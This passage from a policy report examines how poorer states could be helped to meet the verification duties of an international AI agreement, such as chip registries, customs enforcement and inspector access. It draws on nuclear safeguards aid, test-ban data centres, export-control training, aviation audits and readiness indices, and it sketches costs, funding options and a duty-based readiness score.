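| Nuclear law does not cover everything that safeguards require | About a quarter of states | Parliament and the justice ministry |
| The national authority has limited ability to check operators' data | 20 states with at least one facility | The nuclear regulator |
| Declarations under an additional protocol are late or missing | Over 30 per cent of states with such a protocol | The regulator, with data from companies and other ministries |
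| Inspectors have trouble getting visas | About a tenth of states | The foreign ministry |
| The state rejects some inspectors or takes very long to accept them | About a fifth of states | The foreign ministry |
| IAEA equipment gets stuck at customs | 14 per cent of shipments outside the EU | The customs service |

Some states had no national authority for safeguards, and others had one that lacked legal power, money or independence from the companies it oversaw. These problems took up inspectors' time, and for 21 states inspectors had to make an extra effort to get their questions answered. The problems did not give the IAEA reason to suspect a weapons programme.

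Four of the six problems in the table arise outside the nuclear regulator, so training its staff would not solve them. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty. For example, MIRI's draft gives a state 24 hours to open a suspected site, but an inspector could easily wait longer than that for a visa.

### From courses to a plan for each country

Most of the IAEA's help is written guidance and training. In the year to June 2025 it trained more than 358 experts from 147 states, an average of two to three per state. It also runs a nine-month traineeship for young professionals, which 191 people from 75 states have completed since 1983, again an average of two to three per state.

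Trained staff can change jobs and take their knowledge with them. An IAEA advisory mission, known as ISSAS, examines the whole national system rather than training individuals. As Mutluer describes in *Working together to meet safeguards obligations*, a team makes a preparatory visit, then reads the state's laws and procedures, interviews officials and watches them work. Afterward it writes a report and agrees on an action plan with the government. The IAEA carried out 24 of these missions in 23 countries between 2004 and 2021, fewer than two a year.

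The mission's report is confidential, according to Yamada's *Fulfilling safeguards obligations with IAEA assistance*. This probably makes officials more candid about their failings, but outsiders cannot see what was wrong or whether anyone fixed it.

COMPASS puts the mission, the courses and other practical help into one plan that lasts several years. IAEA staff and national officials first assess six areas together:

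- laws and regulations
- accounting for nuclear material and reporting on it
- export and import controls
- the computer systems that hold the data
- the state's own inspections, and its arrangements for IAEA inspectors
- money, recruitment and training

They then write a work plan with deadlines and progress indicators. The IAEA looks for up to three partner countries with relevant experience, and one of its officers stays in touch with the government throughout. Every quarter, the IAEA checks progress against the plan, according to its *Progress brief*.

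### What changed in Malaysia

Malaysia took part in the pilot, which ran from September 2020 to March 2023. Nurul Hafiza binti Mohamed Aliasrudin, an official at the country's Department of Atomic Energy, describes the programme in the IAEA's *COMPASS* and calls it "a game changer". The work began with finding the gaps in how Malaysia carried out safeguards. Over the next two years, officials reviewed the regulations, wrote technical guidelines and licence conditions, and improved training inside the national authority.

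The licence conditions may last longest. Guidelines explain how to keep records, but a condition lets the regulator suspend the licence of a company that doesn't keep them. A regulator can often add a condition without a new law, and the condition still applies after the official who wrote it changes jobs.

Her account comes from the office that received the help, and she gives no figures. She also doesn't say which gaps the officials found, or whether Malaysia's reports to the IAEA have become more accurate or timely.

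Skills in one office also don't automatically spread to another. Three years after the pilot ended, Malaysia's trade ministry had to ask customs whether any of Speedmatrix's AI chips had left the country. An import licence that required a report of every transfer would have helped, and Malaysia's nuclear regulator already knew how to write such conditions.

### Did the reports get better?

The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) distinguishes outputs, which are products or services such as a course or a new regulation, from outcomes, which are the benefits they are supposed to produce. For a national safeguards office, the most important outcome is an accurate report that arrives on time.

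The published results of COMPASS are nearly all outputs. The IAEA and its partners carried out 96 activities in the seven pilot countries (Guatemala, Jordan, Malaysia, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and Uzbekistan), about 14 per country. The IAEA says these activities led to new laws, regulations or procedures across the seven countries and improved their technical abilities.

The first regular cycle began in January 2024 with Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana. The IAEA counted 16 activities that year, but eight were opening events and bilateral meetings. The others included a practice inspection at Bangladesh's Rooppur nuclear power station and workshops to help Ghana write its procedures. Bolivia's advisory mission did not take place until March 2025, the fifteenth month of a three-year cycle.

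Xinhua reported that in November 2026 Massimo Aparo, head of the IAEA's safeguards department, listed the completion of this cycle among recent achievements. The IAEA had promised a final report on the cycle and planned a long-term evaluation, but neither appears to be public yet. The IAEA also does not seem to have named the countries for another cycle.

Nobody appears to have published figures on whether the 11 countries now send fewer late reports, make fewer mistakes or answer inspectors' questions faster. The IAEA must have much of the data, since its 2019 report tabulates the accounting reports it received from each state. It could compare each country's record before and after COMPASS, and compare those records with the records of similar countries that didn't get this help. With only 11 countries, the comparison would be imprecise. Governments that ask for help are probably keener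 to improve than those that don't, which would make the programme look more effective than it was.

An earlier effort did count outcomes. In 2019 the IAEA picked 19 states that had never sent their first report on nuclear material or their first declaration under an additional protocol. It identified the main causes and made a plan to help each national authority. By the time it reported to its board in April 2020, one state had sent the declaration and another had sent the report. This suggests that even a good plan may not produce reports quickly, though these were among the hardest cases and the IAEA had been working on them for little more than a year at most.

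COMPASS is also small. In 2019, roughly 45 of the 183 states under safeguards, about a quarter, had gaps in their nuclear laws. At a rate of four countries every three years, the IAEA would need 34 years to help them all. Helping just the 20 states that had nuclear facilities and weak checks on operators' data would take 15 years. In January 2026, the IAEA still listed strengthening national systems and being able to "monitor and measure progress" among the 17 abilities for which it most needed outside support.

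### Who pays

The IAEA's regular budget covers inspections, but COMPASS depends mainly on voluntary contributions. Nine countries gave money for the 2024–2026 cycle: Australia, Belgium, France, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Sweden, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Other countries lend experts or host visits. Saudi Arabia had itself received help in the preceding pilot. In the pilot, Britain contributed money and its nuclear regulator advised one country on a national training plan, according to UKNNL's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*.

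No cost per country appears to be public. The Belgian Foreign Ministry's *Belgium supports International Atomic Energy Agency activities in Ukraine and elsewhere* lists €100,000 for improving states' capacity in safeguards and nuclear accounting, some of which may have gone to COMPASS. If we guess that an average activity costs $25,000, including travel and staff time but not equipment, 14 activities would cost $350,000. That would be close to the earlier estimate for running a chip registry for one year in a country with five covered clusters. The government would still have to pay its own officials every year after the assistance ended.

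Voluntary funding can also stop. The IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*, written for possible donors, lists "No annual commitments" as an attraction. This makes it easier for a government to start giving, but a country halfway through a three-year plan cannot be sure of funding for the rest. The shortage goes well beyond COMPASS. The IAEA's *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022—2023* (2022) reports that verification work worth €69.1 million had no regular funding in the 2022–2023 budget, up from €45.7 million four years earlier. The IAEA now wants some donors to commit to particular areas, such as training, for longer periods.

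### Sharing the work: Euratom and ABACC

Some states share much of their nuclear accounting. The oldest arrangement is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. Six countries founded it in 1957, and all EU members now belong to it. Companies that hold nuclear material report to the European Commission, which keeps the accounts, sends its own inspectors and reports to the IAEA. The Commission can also punish companies directly and, in serious cases, take away their nuclear material.

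A small EU country therefore doesn't have to build a complete accounting system of its own, but it still needs some people who understand the subject. Finland's regulator, for example, works with both the Commission and the IAEA on safeguards for the country's underground spent fuel repository.

Argentina and Brazil set up their joint agency, ABACC, in 1991 because both had run secretive nuclear programmes and each wanted to know what the other was doing. Each country's inspectors check the other's facilities under a common accounting system. Both countries keep their own national authorities, so ABACC doesn't save them much work, but it does give them more confidence in each other.

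The IAEA's agreements with the two bodies require it to use the regional system and avoid unnecessary duplication, but its inspectors take their own measurements, and the agency looks for undeclared material itself and reaches its own conclusions. The three organisations share some tools. The IAEA and the Commission developed software for reviewing monitoring data, and the IAEA has been trying out an ABACC method for sampling uranium gas in three countries.

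For AI chips, a Euratom-style office would suit a group of small countries that could not each afford a registry. They would have to let it demand records from companies in every member country and fine those that refused, which would be a large concession for governments without anything like the EU's common courts. Governments would give up less under the ABACC model. Malaysia and Singapore, for instance, could let their officers visit chip importers together and compare serial numbers, while each country kept the power to punish its own companies.

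### Help came after joining

A state must have a safeguards agreement before it can apply for COMPASS, according to the IAEA's *COMPASS* page for applicants. The IAEA helps states without an agreement to conclude one, but most of the work on their national systems comes after that, sometimes many years after. Cameroon's agreement dates from December 2004, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, and its COMPASS assistance began 19 years later. Tajikistan also took on its obligations in 2004, and the national training course that Mutluer mentions took place in 2018.

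States can join the nuclear safeguards system before they have a working national system, but membership obliges them to have one. The main advantage is that weak states come under the rules at once. They at least accept a duty to give the IAEA reports and access, which they would not owe outside the system, even if they need years of help to do so properly. A long delay also does little harm when a country has no reactor and only a few kilograms of uranium in hospital equipment.

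A long delay could do a lot of harm with AI chips, because a country can go from 24 chips to 10,000 within months. In its first regular cycle, COMPASS took up to eight months to assess needs and write work plans, and longer for Bolivia. MIRI's draft allows 120 days for the whole first register.

An AI agreement could still admit a weak state first and help it afterwards, as long as the help came before any large shipments of chips. An advisory mission could visit within a few months of the state joining, and exporters could hold back large shipments, as in the small-compute protocol, until the mission confirmed that the state had a reporting law and somebody to enforce it. The government would then have a strong reason to request the mission early, which Cameroon never had under nuclear safeguards.

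## What would aid for an AI agreement pay for, and who would provide it?

If a visiting mission finds that a country has no reporting law, somebody has to pay for writing one. Two aid programmes in other fields already do similar work. The organisation behind the nuclear test ban helps poorer states judge evidence for themselves, and the United States trains foreign customs officers to find smuggled weapons technology.

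### Helping states judge nuclear tests for themselves

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions, including the underground ones that the 1963 treaty left out. It has not entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already collects data from more than 300 monitoring facilities. The facilities detect ground shaking, sound in the sea and air, and traces of radioactive material. Staff in Vienna process the data and send it to member states. *Enhancing the Role of National Data Centres in CTBT Verification* (Chaari, 2025) quotes the treaty's rule that "final judgments" about any event, including whether it was a nuclear explosion, remain with the states.

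A government needs its own experts to make that judgement. They work at a national data centre, which is an office of analysts, not a building full of AI chips. CTBTO's *National Data Centre Capacity Building* describes these centres as the bodies that advise their governments on verifying the treaty. Jamaica's is the earthquake unit at the University of the West Indies.

In 2022 the CTBTO began helping more states set up such offices. According to CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*, it gives them secure access to the data, computers and training, and donations from the European Union and Monaco cover part of the cost. CTBTO's *Voluntary Contributions* (2025) lists eight states that received equipment in 2025: Bangladesh, Eswatini, Jamaica, Mexico, South Africa, The Gambia, Tunisia and Yemen. The Yemeni office runs on 42 solar panels and 12 batteries and gets its internet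 by satellite. A chip registry in a country with frequent power cuts would need similar power and internet equipment, which planners could easily forget to include in the budget.

Other countries give software or staff instead of money. In 2025 a Norwegian foundation and France's atomic energy commission donated software that checks the quality of monitoring data. Australia, France, South Korea and Russia lent experts or junior staff, which shows that governments that agree on little else can support the same technical body.

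The whole effort is cheap. Some years ago the organisation spent about $3 million of its roughly $130 million annual budget on capacity building, outreach and training. Its published results are mostly counts of installations and courses, which do not show how many of the new offices could tell an explosion from an earthquake without help.

The data also has everyday uses, which gives governments a reason to keep paying for the equipment. Italy and the EU paid for work that restored the flow of data from two seismic stations in Indonesia. The same data helps Indonesia warn its people of tsunamis. A chip registry has no benefit as obvious, although electricity grid planners might find it useful.

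### Training customs officers

The State Department runs the American programme, Export Control and Related Border Security (EXBS). According to *Export Control and Related Border Security*, a description published by the White House Office of Management and Budget, EXBS trains border guards and police to find illegal shipments, investigate them and prosecute the people responsible. It also helps ports get screening equipment, helps governments set up licensing authorities and explains the rules to companies.

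That covers most of the steps in export enforcement. The programme officially targets weapons and the technology for making them, not AI chips, but officers who have learned to doubt a crate labelled "machine parts" can learn to do the same with "computer components". Adding AI servers to the existing courses would probably cost far less than starting a new programme.

In 2004 OMB rated EXBS "Effective", its highest grade, partly because the programme had ambitious goals and multi-year plans. That rating is more than twenty years old, and it assessed how well the programme was run, not how much smuggling its trainees stopped.

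Training local officers is much cheaper than sending American ones. For 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security requested $106 million and 226 positions, mainly to hire more enforcement agents at home and more than double the number of its export control officers abroad. That is about $470,000 per position, enough to pay six or seven officials at the $70,000 each assumed earlier for a registry office.

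### What is on offer for AI

The largest new body is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and will host in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). They came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, so the United States was not among them. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, Xinhua reported, but the founders were still setting the organisation up.

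According to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026), the priorities of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization are capacity building, matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations. Capacity building here means policy exchanges, technical cooperation, training and joint research. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) also lists safe and trustworthy AI among the organisation's aims. None of the announced work covers chip registries, customs or model evaluation, and no budget appears to be public. CCTV also reported that joining would not place unnecessary limits on a country's AI development, and an organisation that recruits members on that basis would have trouble asking them for a list of their chips.

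The UN has a more detailed plan but doesn't appear to have the money for it. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the Secretary-General proposed a Global Fund for AI with initial funding of $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, it would give the least prepared countries a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models, and help them write a national AI strategy. In 2024, 59 per cent of UN members and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no such strategy.

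The plan includes training for regulators, which could help a registry office. One example is a German course in AI governance. Reportedly, "over 87 per cent" of its graduates implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. It is hard to know what that figure measures, because no single official can implement a national strategy.

Private money also goes mainly to the use of AI. The Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion in September 2026 to widen access to AI, according to AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1.2b* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Many recipients would choose the same priority. Grigorian argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026) that heavily indebted governments have little room in their budgets for costly AI policies, and that their best opportunity is to help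 businesses use AI.

The closest things to aid for verification are Britain's offer to share the expertise of its AI Security Institute and the State Department's EXBS program, if the department extended it to chips. Nobody seems to be offering to pay for a registry.

Aid for using AI could add to a state's compliance work. If the UN fund spent $300 million on H100s at 2025 prices and divided them equally among 40 countries, each would get about 240 chips, 15 times the threshold for a covered cluster in MIRI's draft. All 40 countries would then have to meet the draft's full duties, but the grant would not cover any of that work. A donor that gives chips should also pay for registering them.

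### A package for a country with one foreign data centre

A hypothetical lower-middle-income country has four small computing clusters at universities and banks. It joins an agreement like MIRI's in the same month it approves a foreign company's data centre for 10,000 H100s. The chips are due 14 months later, so the aid has to be delivered within that time.

| Order | What the aid buys | When | Cost over three years |
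|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Interim rules, then a reporting law based on a model text | Months 1–12 | $100,000–$250,000 |
| 2 | Four to ten staff | From month 1 | $360,000–$1.8 million |
| 3 | A first count of chips, with borrowed inspectors | Months 2–4 | $50,000–$150,000 |
| 4 | Registry software, secure computers and backup power | Months 4–8 | $150,000–$400,000 |
| 5 | Customs training and equipment | Months 6–12 | $150,000–$500,000 |
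| 6 | A share in a regional evaluation office | From month 13 | $200,000–$450,000 |
| | **Total** | | **$1.0 million–$3.6 million** |

The staff line assumes an official costs $30,000 to $60,000 a year, less than the figure used earlier because salaries in such a country are lower. The low end of the customs line covers six courses at $25,000 each, and the high end adds equipment and several months' help from an experienced foreign officer. The evaluation office is the four-person team costed earlier at $900,000 a year, which questions other people's test results. Either four or nine countries share it. The remaining lines are guesses, and a country that already had good computers or a suitable law would need less.

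The law is the priority, but parliament could easily take a year to pass one, so the government should start with conditions in the data centre's building permit and electricity contract. These can require the company to list its chips, name its customers and admit inspectors. They would not bind the universities and banks, but those would probably answer a written request from a ministry.

With four staff, the office could have a head, a lawyer, an inspector and someone to run the database. With ten, it could add two more inspectors, a customs specialist, a data-centre engineer, a security specialist and someone to deal with the tenants. The first count can go into a spreadsheet, because waiting for the proper software would use up most of the 120 days the draft allows for the first register.

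Customs training has to finish before the chips arrive, so officers can record serial numbers at the port and later recognise the same servers if someone tries to export them. Evaluation can wait, because the country has no AI developer and no early decision depends on how it interprets test results.

In month 13 the international body could hold a practice inspection at one of the universities. If it went well, exporters would send the first 1,000 chips, and the other 9,000 once the office had matched the first batch to its records.

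Donors often tie payments to results. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002 on that basis, and the UN plan would copy its approach for AI. But if a registry's funding depends on having no discrepancies in its records, officials have a good reason not to look for any. It would be better for the international body to hold back some of the chip makers' sales records and check how many of those chips the registry office finds by itself.

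After three years, the office would cost about $280,000 to $1 million a year for salaries, upkeep, refresher courses and its share of the evaluation team. That is 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the price of the data centre's chips, so a yearly fee on the data centre, agreed before approval as in the earlier example, could replace donor funding.

### What could go wrong

Trained staff may leave, most obviously for the data centre next door. If each official has a one in four chance of leaving in any year, the chance that a given official stays for three years is 0.75³, or 42 per cent. An office with one person who understands the registry would therefore have a 58 per cent chance of losing that person before the aid ended. With three such people, leaving independently, the chance of losing them all is 0.58³, or about 19 per cent. The best remedy is to train several people for each important job and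 repeat the courses every year. Higher pay also helps, as do contracts that require staff who leave early to repay part of the cost of their training. An inspector who joins the data centre brings it useful knowledge of the rules, but should not deal with the old office for a year or so.

Voluntary funding can stop when a donor's politics change, which is also the weakness of COMPASS. For 2026, the American administration asked for about $6.2 billion in international security aid of all kinds, and Congress approved $8.9 billion, according to USGLC's *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending*. Programmes like EXBS depend on the outcome of that negotiation every year. Donors to vaccine programmes avoided this problem by making legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sold bonds against those pledges, which nearly doubled the money that the vaccine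 alliance Gavi had in its first five years of using the scheme. A $3.6 million package is too small to justify bonds, but donors could put all three years' money in an account held by the international body before the first official is hired.

Donors also gain influence, sometimes through small decisions such as whom to train. In Mexico, EXBS worked from an office in the American embassy, and the embassy's political and economic sections helped nominate people for training, according to the State Department's internal watchdog, the OIG. That may be a sensible way to find good candidates, but a registry official who owes a career to a foreign embassy would find it hard to refuse it a copy of the register, which would interest any donor.

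The remedy is to send the money through the international body, let the government choose its own staff, keep the data in the country and use software whose code anyone can inspect. Having several donors also helps. A government could take legal advice from Shanghai and customs training from Washington if both accepted the same format for the register. Companies also need oversight. The UN plan calls for publishing the fund's contributions and decisions and limiting the influence of commercial interests, but a chip maker that paid for registries would be a difficult case under any such rule.

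Some aid could be dangerous. A specialist who can use a model without safeguards to break into a test network has most of the skills needed to break into a real one. The package therefore pays for people to question results but doesn't give them models without safeguards. Those who want to learn more could spend a few months at an established institute, working on its computers.

Gifts of computing power are harder to judge, because even modest ones are enough for serious work. At $3 per chip per hour, $100,000 of cloud credit buys about 33,000 hours on an H100. At the speed assumed earlier, that comes to

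33,000 × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 10^15 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP,

which is five times the level at which MIRI's draft requires permission for a training run. A donor that wanted to stay below that level would have to limit each project to about $20,000. Credit is still safer than a gift of chips, because the cloud company can see how much a project has used and cut it off. A recipient that needs more should get it, but through the same permission process as everyone else.

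### Who should pay

If 60 countries needed this package, the total cost would be between $60 million and $216 million over three years. The next table compares three ways of raising a round $50 million a year.

| | Assessed contributions | Levy on new AI chips | Voluntary gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Every member, by a fixed formula | Chip makers, who pass the cost on to buyers | Willing governments, foundations and companies |
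| What $50 million a year requires | About $11 million from the United States, at its 2019 share of the test-ban budget | About $1.30 per H100-equivalent | A few large donors |
| When it could start | When the agreement takes effect | When the states where the chip makers are based pass a law | Immediately |
| Main weakness | A large member can pay late | A few governments can block it | Any donor can stop |

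*The CTBT is in danger* (2019) puts the American share of the test-ban organisation's assessed contributions at 22.47 per cent, the largest of any member. Assessed contributions are steadier than gifts and give donors less room to favour particular recipients. But members negotiate the total, and an office in a poor country is easy to cut when a rich member wants to pay less.

The levy is tiny because the industry is growing so fast. The world had about 17 million H100-equivalents, according to Stanford HAI, and 3.3-fold growth in a year would add another 39 million. Even the lowest rate the UN plan suggests for voluntary contributions from technology companies, 0.01 per cent of a sale, would be about $3 on an H100 at 2025 prices. A similar charge on airline tickets has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year.

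Unlike the airline charge, a chip levy could also help authorities track what was taxed. If chip makers paid it at the factory and listed the serial numbers with each payment, the receipts would record every new chip, including those that smugglers later bought. National authorities could compare the receipts with their registers instead of asking each maker for its sales figures.

Of these sources, only gifts could pay for anything in 2027, so they should cover the first few countries. The levy is the best choice for the long run, with assessed contributions as a fallback if chip sales collapse. The levy would need the agreement of the United States and Taiwan, where the main chip companies are based. Neither is likely to tax its own industry unless China charges the same on the chips it makes for itself.

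## Can a state's readiness be measured?

A donor has to choose which states to fund, and an exporter holding back chips has to decide when the importing state's registry office is ready for them. Both would like a readiness index, which is a score or profile meant to show how well prepared a state is for a task. Several organisations publish one for AI, but these indices mostly measure how well a country could use AI, and a government can be good at that without knowing where its chips are.

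### What the AI indices count

Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index. The 2025 edition (Iida, Rahim and colleagues, 2026) assesses how far each government can "harness AI to benefit the public". It scores 195 countries on 69 indicators under six headings: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Under an agreement, a high infrastructure score would mostly mean that a state has more chips to track. The United States ranks first overall and scores 91.8 out of 100 for infrastructure, but it has no national chip register.

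The 2024 edition's infrastructure figures came from telecommunications indexes, a business survey and the Top500 list of supercomputers, according to *Data Critique*, an analysis on a UCLA website. Owners enter the Top500 voluntarily, so the leased building would not be on the list.

States also score points for planning. Egypt and Serbia both score 100 for policy capacity, which covers a government's vision for AI, the resources behind it and its work with other countries. The United States and China score 92.5. A plan for using AI in hospitals doesn't help anyone count servers, though a government that plans well will probably find it easier to set up a registry.

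The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* is even less closely related to the duties of an agreement. It covers 174 economies, with data as of 2023, and averages four equally weighted parts: digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and regulation. IMF staff scale each indicator from 0 (the worst country) to 1 (the best) and average the indicators within each part. Infrastructure has ten indicators, so the number of fixed telephone lines and the reliability of the post each make up 2.5 per cent of a country's total score. A measure of government effectiveness and public accountability, which matters for nearly every duty, makes up about an eighth of the score.

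Requiring a licence to import AI chips would help a registry office but could slightly lower a country's score on the IMF's index, because the IMF marks countries down for barriers to trade. The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries, since several of its indicators are based on people's opinions.

UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) produces a report and a plan rather than a rank. A consultant or research organisation fills in a long questionnaire with help from officials, academics, companies and civil society. The questions follow UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, so many concern privacy, equality and public trust. On computing, the team reports the number of data centres per person, the distance to the nearest one, and whether the government has a cloud policy for AI. According to the OECD's *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026),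 the assessors noted that Cambodia was working on data protection and cybersecurity laws but had no finished national AI strategy. A verifier would learn little about Cambodia's chips from these findings.

These visits could still be useful. The UN Development Programme's *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (2026) draws on 26 similar national assessments by the agency, and ten more are under way. A team already interviewing ministries could, with little extra work, ask whether anyone has to report AI servers to the government and which official may enter a data centre.

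### Malaysia's score and Malaysia's chips

Malaysia is an example of how loosely a general readiness score matches the duties in an agreement. It ranks 38th in the Oxford index, ahead of about four-fifths of countries. The table compares its scores with what was publicly known about its enforcement in late 2026. Matching each duty to the nearest index heading is a matter of judgement.

| Duty | Nearest heading, with Malaysia's score | The position in late 2026 |
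|---|---|---|
| Register chips | AI infrastructure, 60.5 | No import licence, so no licensing record of the chips that should be there |
| Control exports | None | A permit rule that covers transit, and several seizures |
| Know who uses the chips | None | No duty on data centres to disclose end users |
| Evaluate models | Resilience, 38.3 | Not among the ten founders of the international testing network |
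| Make and enforce rules | Governance, 78.5 | New permit rule enforced at the airport; importers' later transfers unknown |

An official who relied on the rank would have missed both Malaysia's strength on transit and its weak records. The low resilience score is not a clear warning, since Libya, which ranks 134th overall, scores 47.6 under the same heading. Resilience covers social, economic and environmental problems as well as security, so it is hard to tell what Malaysia is supposed to be worse at.

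Small errors would also matter a great deal if admission depended on a rank. Oxford Insights published the 2025 edition in December, then replaced it in January because some scores were wrong. *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index* (Cruz, 2025) gives the December ranks, with the Philippines 49th and Indonesia 42nd. In the corrected edition, the Philippines rose to 43rd and Indonesia fell to 46th. Under a rule admitting the top 45, the Philippines would have qualified and Indonesia would have lost its place within a month, without either government doing anything.

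### Three measures closer to the work

Other fields have measures that start from a state's duties. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee aviation. Its auditors read documents, interview officials and visit sites to answer several hundred questions about a state's laws, staff, licensing and inspections. The state's score is the share of questions with a satisfactory answer. The state must then write a plan to correct the problems the auditors found.

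ICAO can also declare a significant safety concern when a failing creates an immediate danger, whatever the state's overall percentage. It published one about Thailand in June 2015, after auditors found that the regulator had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. ICAO withdrew it in October 2017, after Thailand had put its airlines through certification again.

Other governments often impose the penalty. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses countries itself and puts each in one of two categories. Thailand was in the lower category from December 2015 to April 2025, and Malaysia from November 2019 to October 2022. Airlines from a country in the lower category can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, which gives finance ministers a reason to care whether their country has enough flight inspectors.

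Joint external evaluations do something similar for health. They began in 2016 to help states carry out the International Health Regulations, the rules on detecting and reporting dangerous outbreaks. A government first scores itself from 1 to 5 on each of about 50 abilities. Foreign experts then visit for around a week, question officials and agree the final scores with them. The evaluation is voluntary and carries no penalty. Its results go into a national plan, which the government can show to donors.

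When officials and visiting assessors agree the scores together, the officials are more willing to admit problems because they have some say in the result. But the assessors also have a reason to be polite and avoid arguing over whether a laboratory deserves a 2 or a 3.

The Institute for Science and International Security, a non-profit in Washington, publishes an export control index that scores 200 countries and territories on their controls over the trade in nuclear and other weapons-related goods. *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024) uses 104 indicators, worth up to 1,300 points, in five groups: international commitments, legislation, the ability to detect trade, the ability to stop its financing, and enforcement. The last two carry the most weight. The scores reflect demonstrated success as well as the rules a country has (Burkhard and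 Albright, 2021, *The Peddling Peril Index*).

The average country earned 579 points, and the lowest score was minus 188. Collectively, countries earned 63 per cent of the points for legislation but only 42 per cent of those for enforcement, so a country's laws are a poor guide to how well it enforces them. Only 76 countries had comprehensive export control legislation.

Albright and colleagues look for two-thirds of the points from countries that can supply weapons technology and half from the rest, including those that smugglers may use for transit. If the parties to an AI agreement were as concerned about ports as about factories, they would probably set a higher mark for transit countries.

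A low score carries no penalty, though several governments have contacted the institute to supply information or find out how to improve. The 2023/2024 edition uses information from 2022 and 2023, so anyone who consulted it about Malaysia in 2026 would have missed the permit rule of July 2025. The index also covers weapons technology, not AI servers.

### Do good scores predict good performance?

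The COVID-19 pandemic tested indices that rate countries' readiness for outbreaks. In October 2019, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, and Johns Hopkins University published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries using public information. The United States ranked first, with 83.5 out of 100, and Britain second. Within a year, both had among the highest death tolls in the world.

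Two countries could be exceptions, but Haider and colleagues (2020), in *Epidemiology & Infection*, compared a wider set of countries. They checked scores on the Global Health Security Index and the joint external evaluations against reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The two sets of scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. Their correlations with deaths were 0.31 and 0.37, so countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths. In a model that also included the share of people aged 65 and over, neither score was a significant predictor of deaths.

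*Pandemic Preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), a study of 177 countries in *The Lancet*, covered the pandemic through September 2021 and adjusted for more differences, including age. It found no meaningful link between either measure and infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infections were lower where people trusted their government and each other. Neither measure gives much information about that trust, or about whether a president would take the advice of a well-equipped health agency.

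The dispute is over how to count deaths. Countries with few tests and poor death records undercount COVID-19 deaths, and these countries also tend to have low preparedness scores. Ledesma and colleagues (2023), in *BMJ Global Health*, tried to remove this bias by using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times, adjusted for the age of each population. When they used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research institute, countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. They did not find a consistent link when they used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported deaths.

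Several members of that team had worked on the index, which is a reason to want a second study but not to dismiss theirs. Their objection to the earlier studies is good, but the relationship still depends on whose estimate of deaths is used. That makes it too uncertain to use in deciding which countries may join a treaty.

AI enforcement has the same reporting problem. If states were scored on a simple count of seizures, one with a better customs service would look worse because it catches more smuggling. Without a reliable figure for smuggling, nobody can properly test the Peddling Peril Index either.

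Aviation has better records because airliner crashes are hard to hide. IATA, the airlines' trade association, audits airlines, and in 2024 those on its register had about 0.9 accidents per million flights, compared with 1.7 for other airlines. This is encouraging, but careful airlines are probably more likely to seek an audit. The figures also cover audits of companies rather than ICAO's audits of governments.

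Airline accidents are so rare that it is difficult to test, country by country, whether audits of governments predict them. Suppose a country's airlines make 100,000 flights a year and have one accident per million flights. They have a 90 per cent chance of getting through a year without one. If they were four times as dangerous, the chance would still be 67 per cent. A country can therefore do terribly in its audit and still go years without an accident. The same test would be harder for an AI agreement, since its members might commit a serious violation once a decade and would try to conceal it.

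### An index built from the duties

The index sketched below is more relevant. It scores states from 0 to 10 on each of six abilities drawn from the duties worked out earlier. The two example states are invented. The port state has an excellent registry but almost no export enforcement, while the landlocked state is mediocre in all six abilities.

| Ability | What earns 10 points | Port state | Landlocked state |
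|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | Officials can demand records, enter buildings and fine owners | 9 | 5 |
| Chip register | Nearly every chip is where the register puts it | 9 | 5 |
| Export enforcement | Officers recognise AI servers and investigate missing ones | 2 | 4 |
| Site access | Inspectors get in within 24 hours | 9 | 6 |
| Questioning test results | Officials find the known errors in an old report | 7 | 4 |
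| Answering other members | Replies arrive on time, with evidence | 6 | 6 |
| **Average** | | **7** | **5** |
| **Weakest ability** | | **2** | **4** |

If an agreement requires an average score of 6, the port state qualifies and the landlocked one does not. The reverse is true if it requires at least 4 for every ability.

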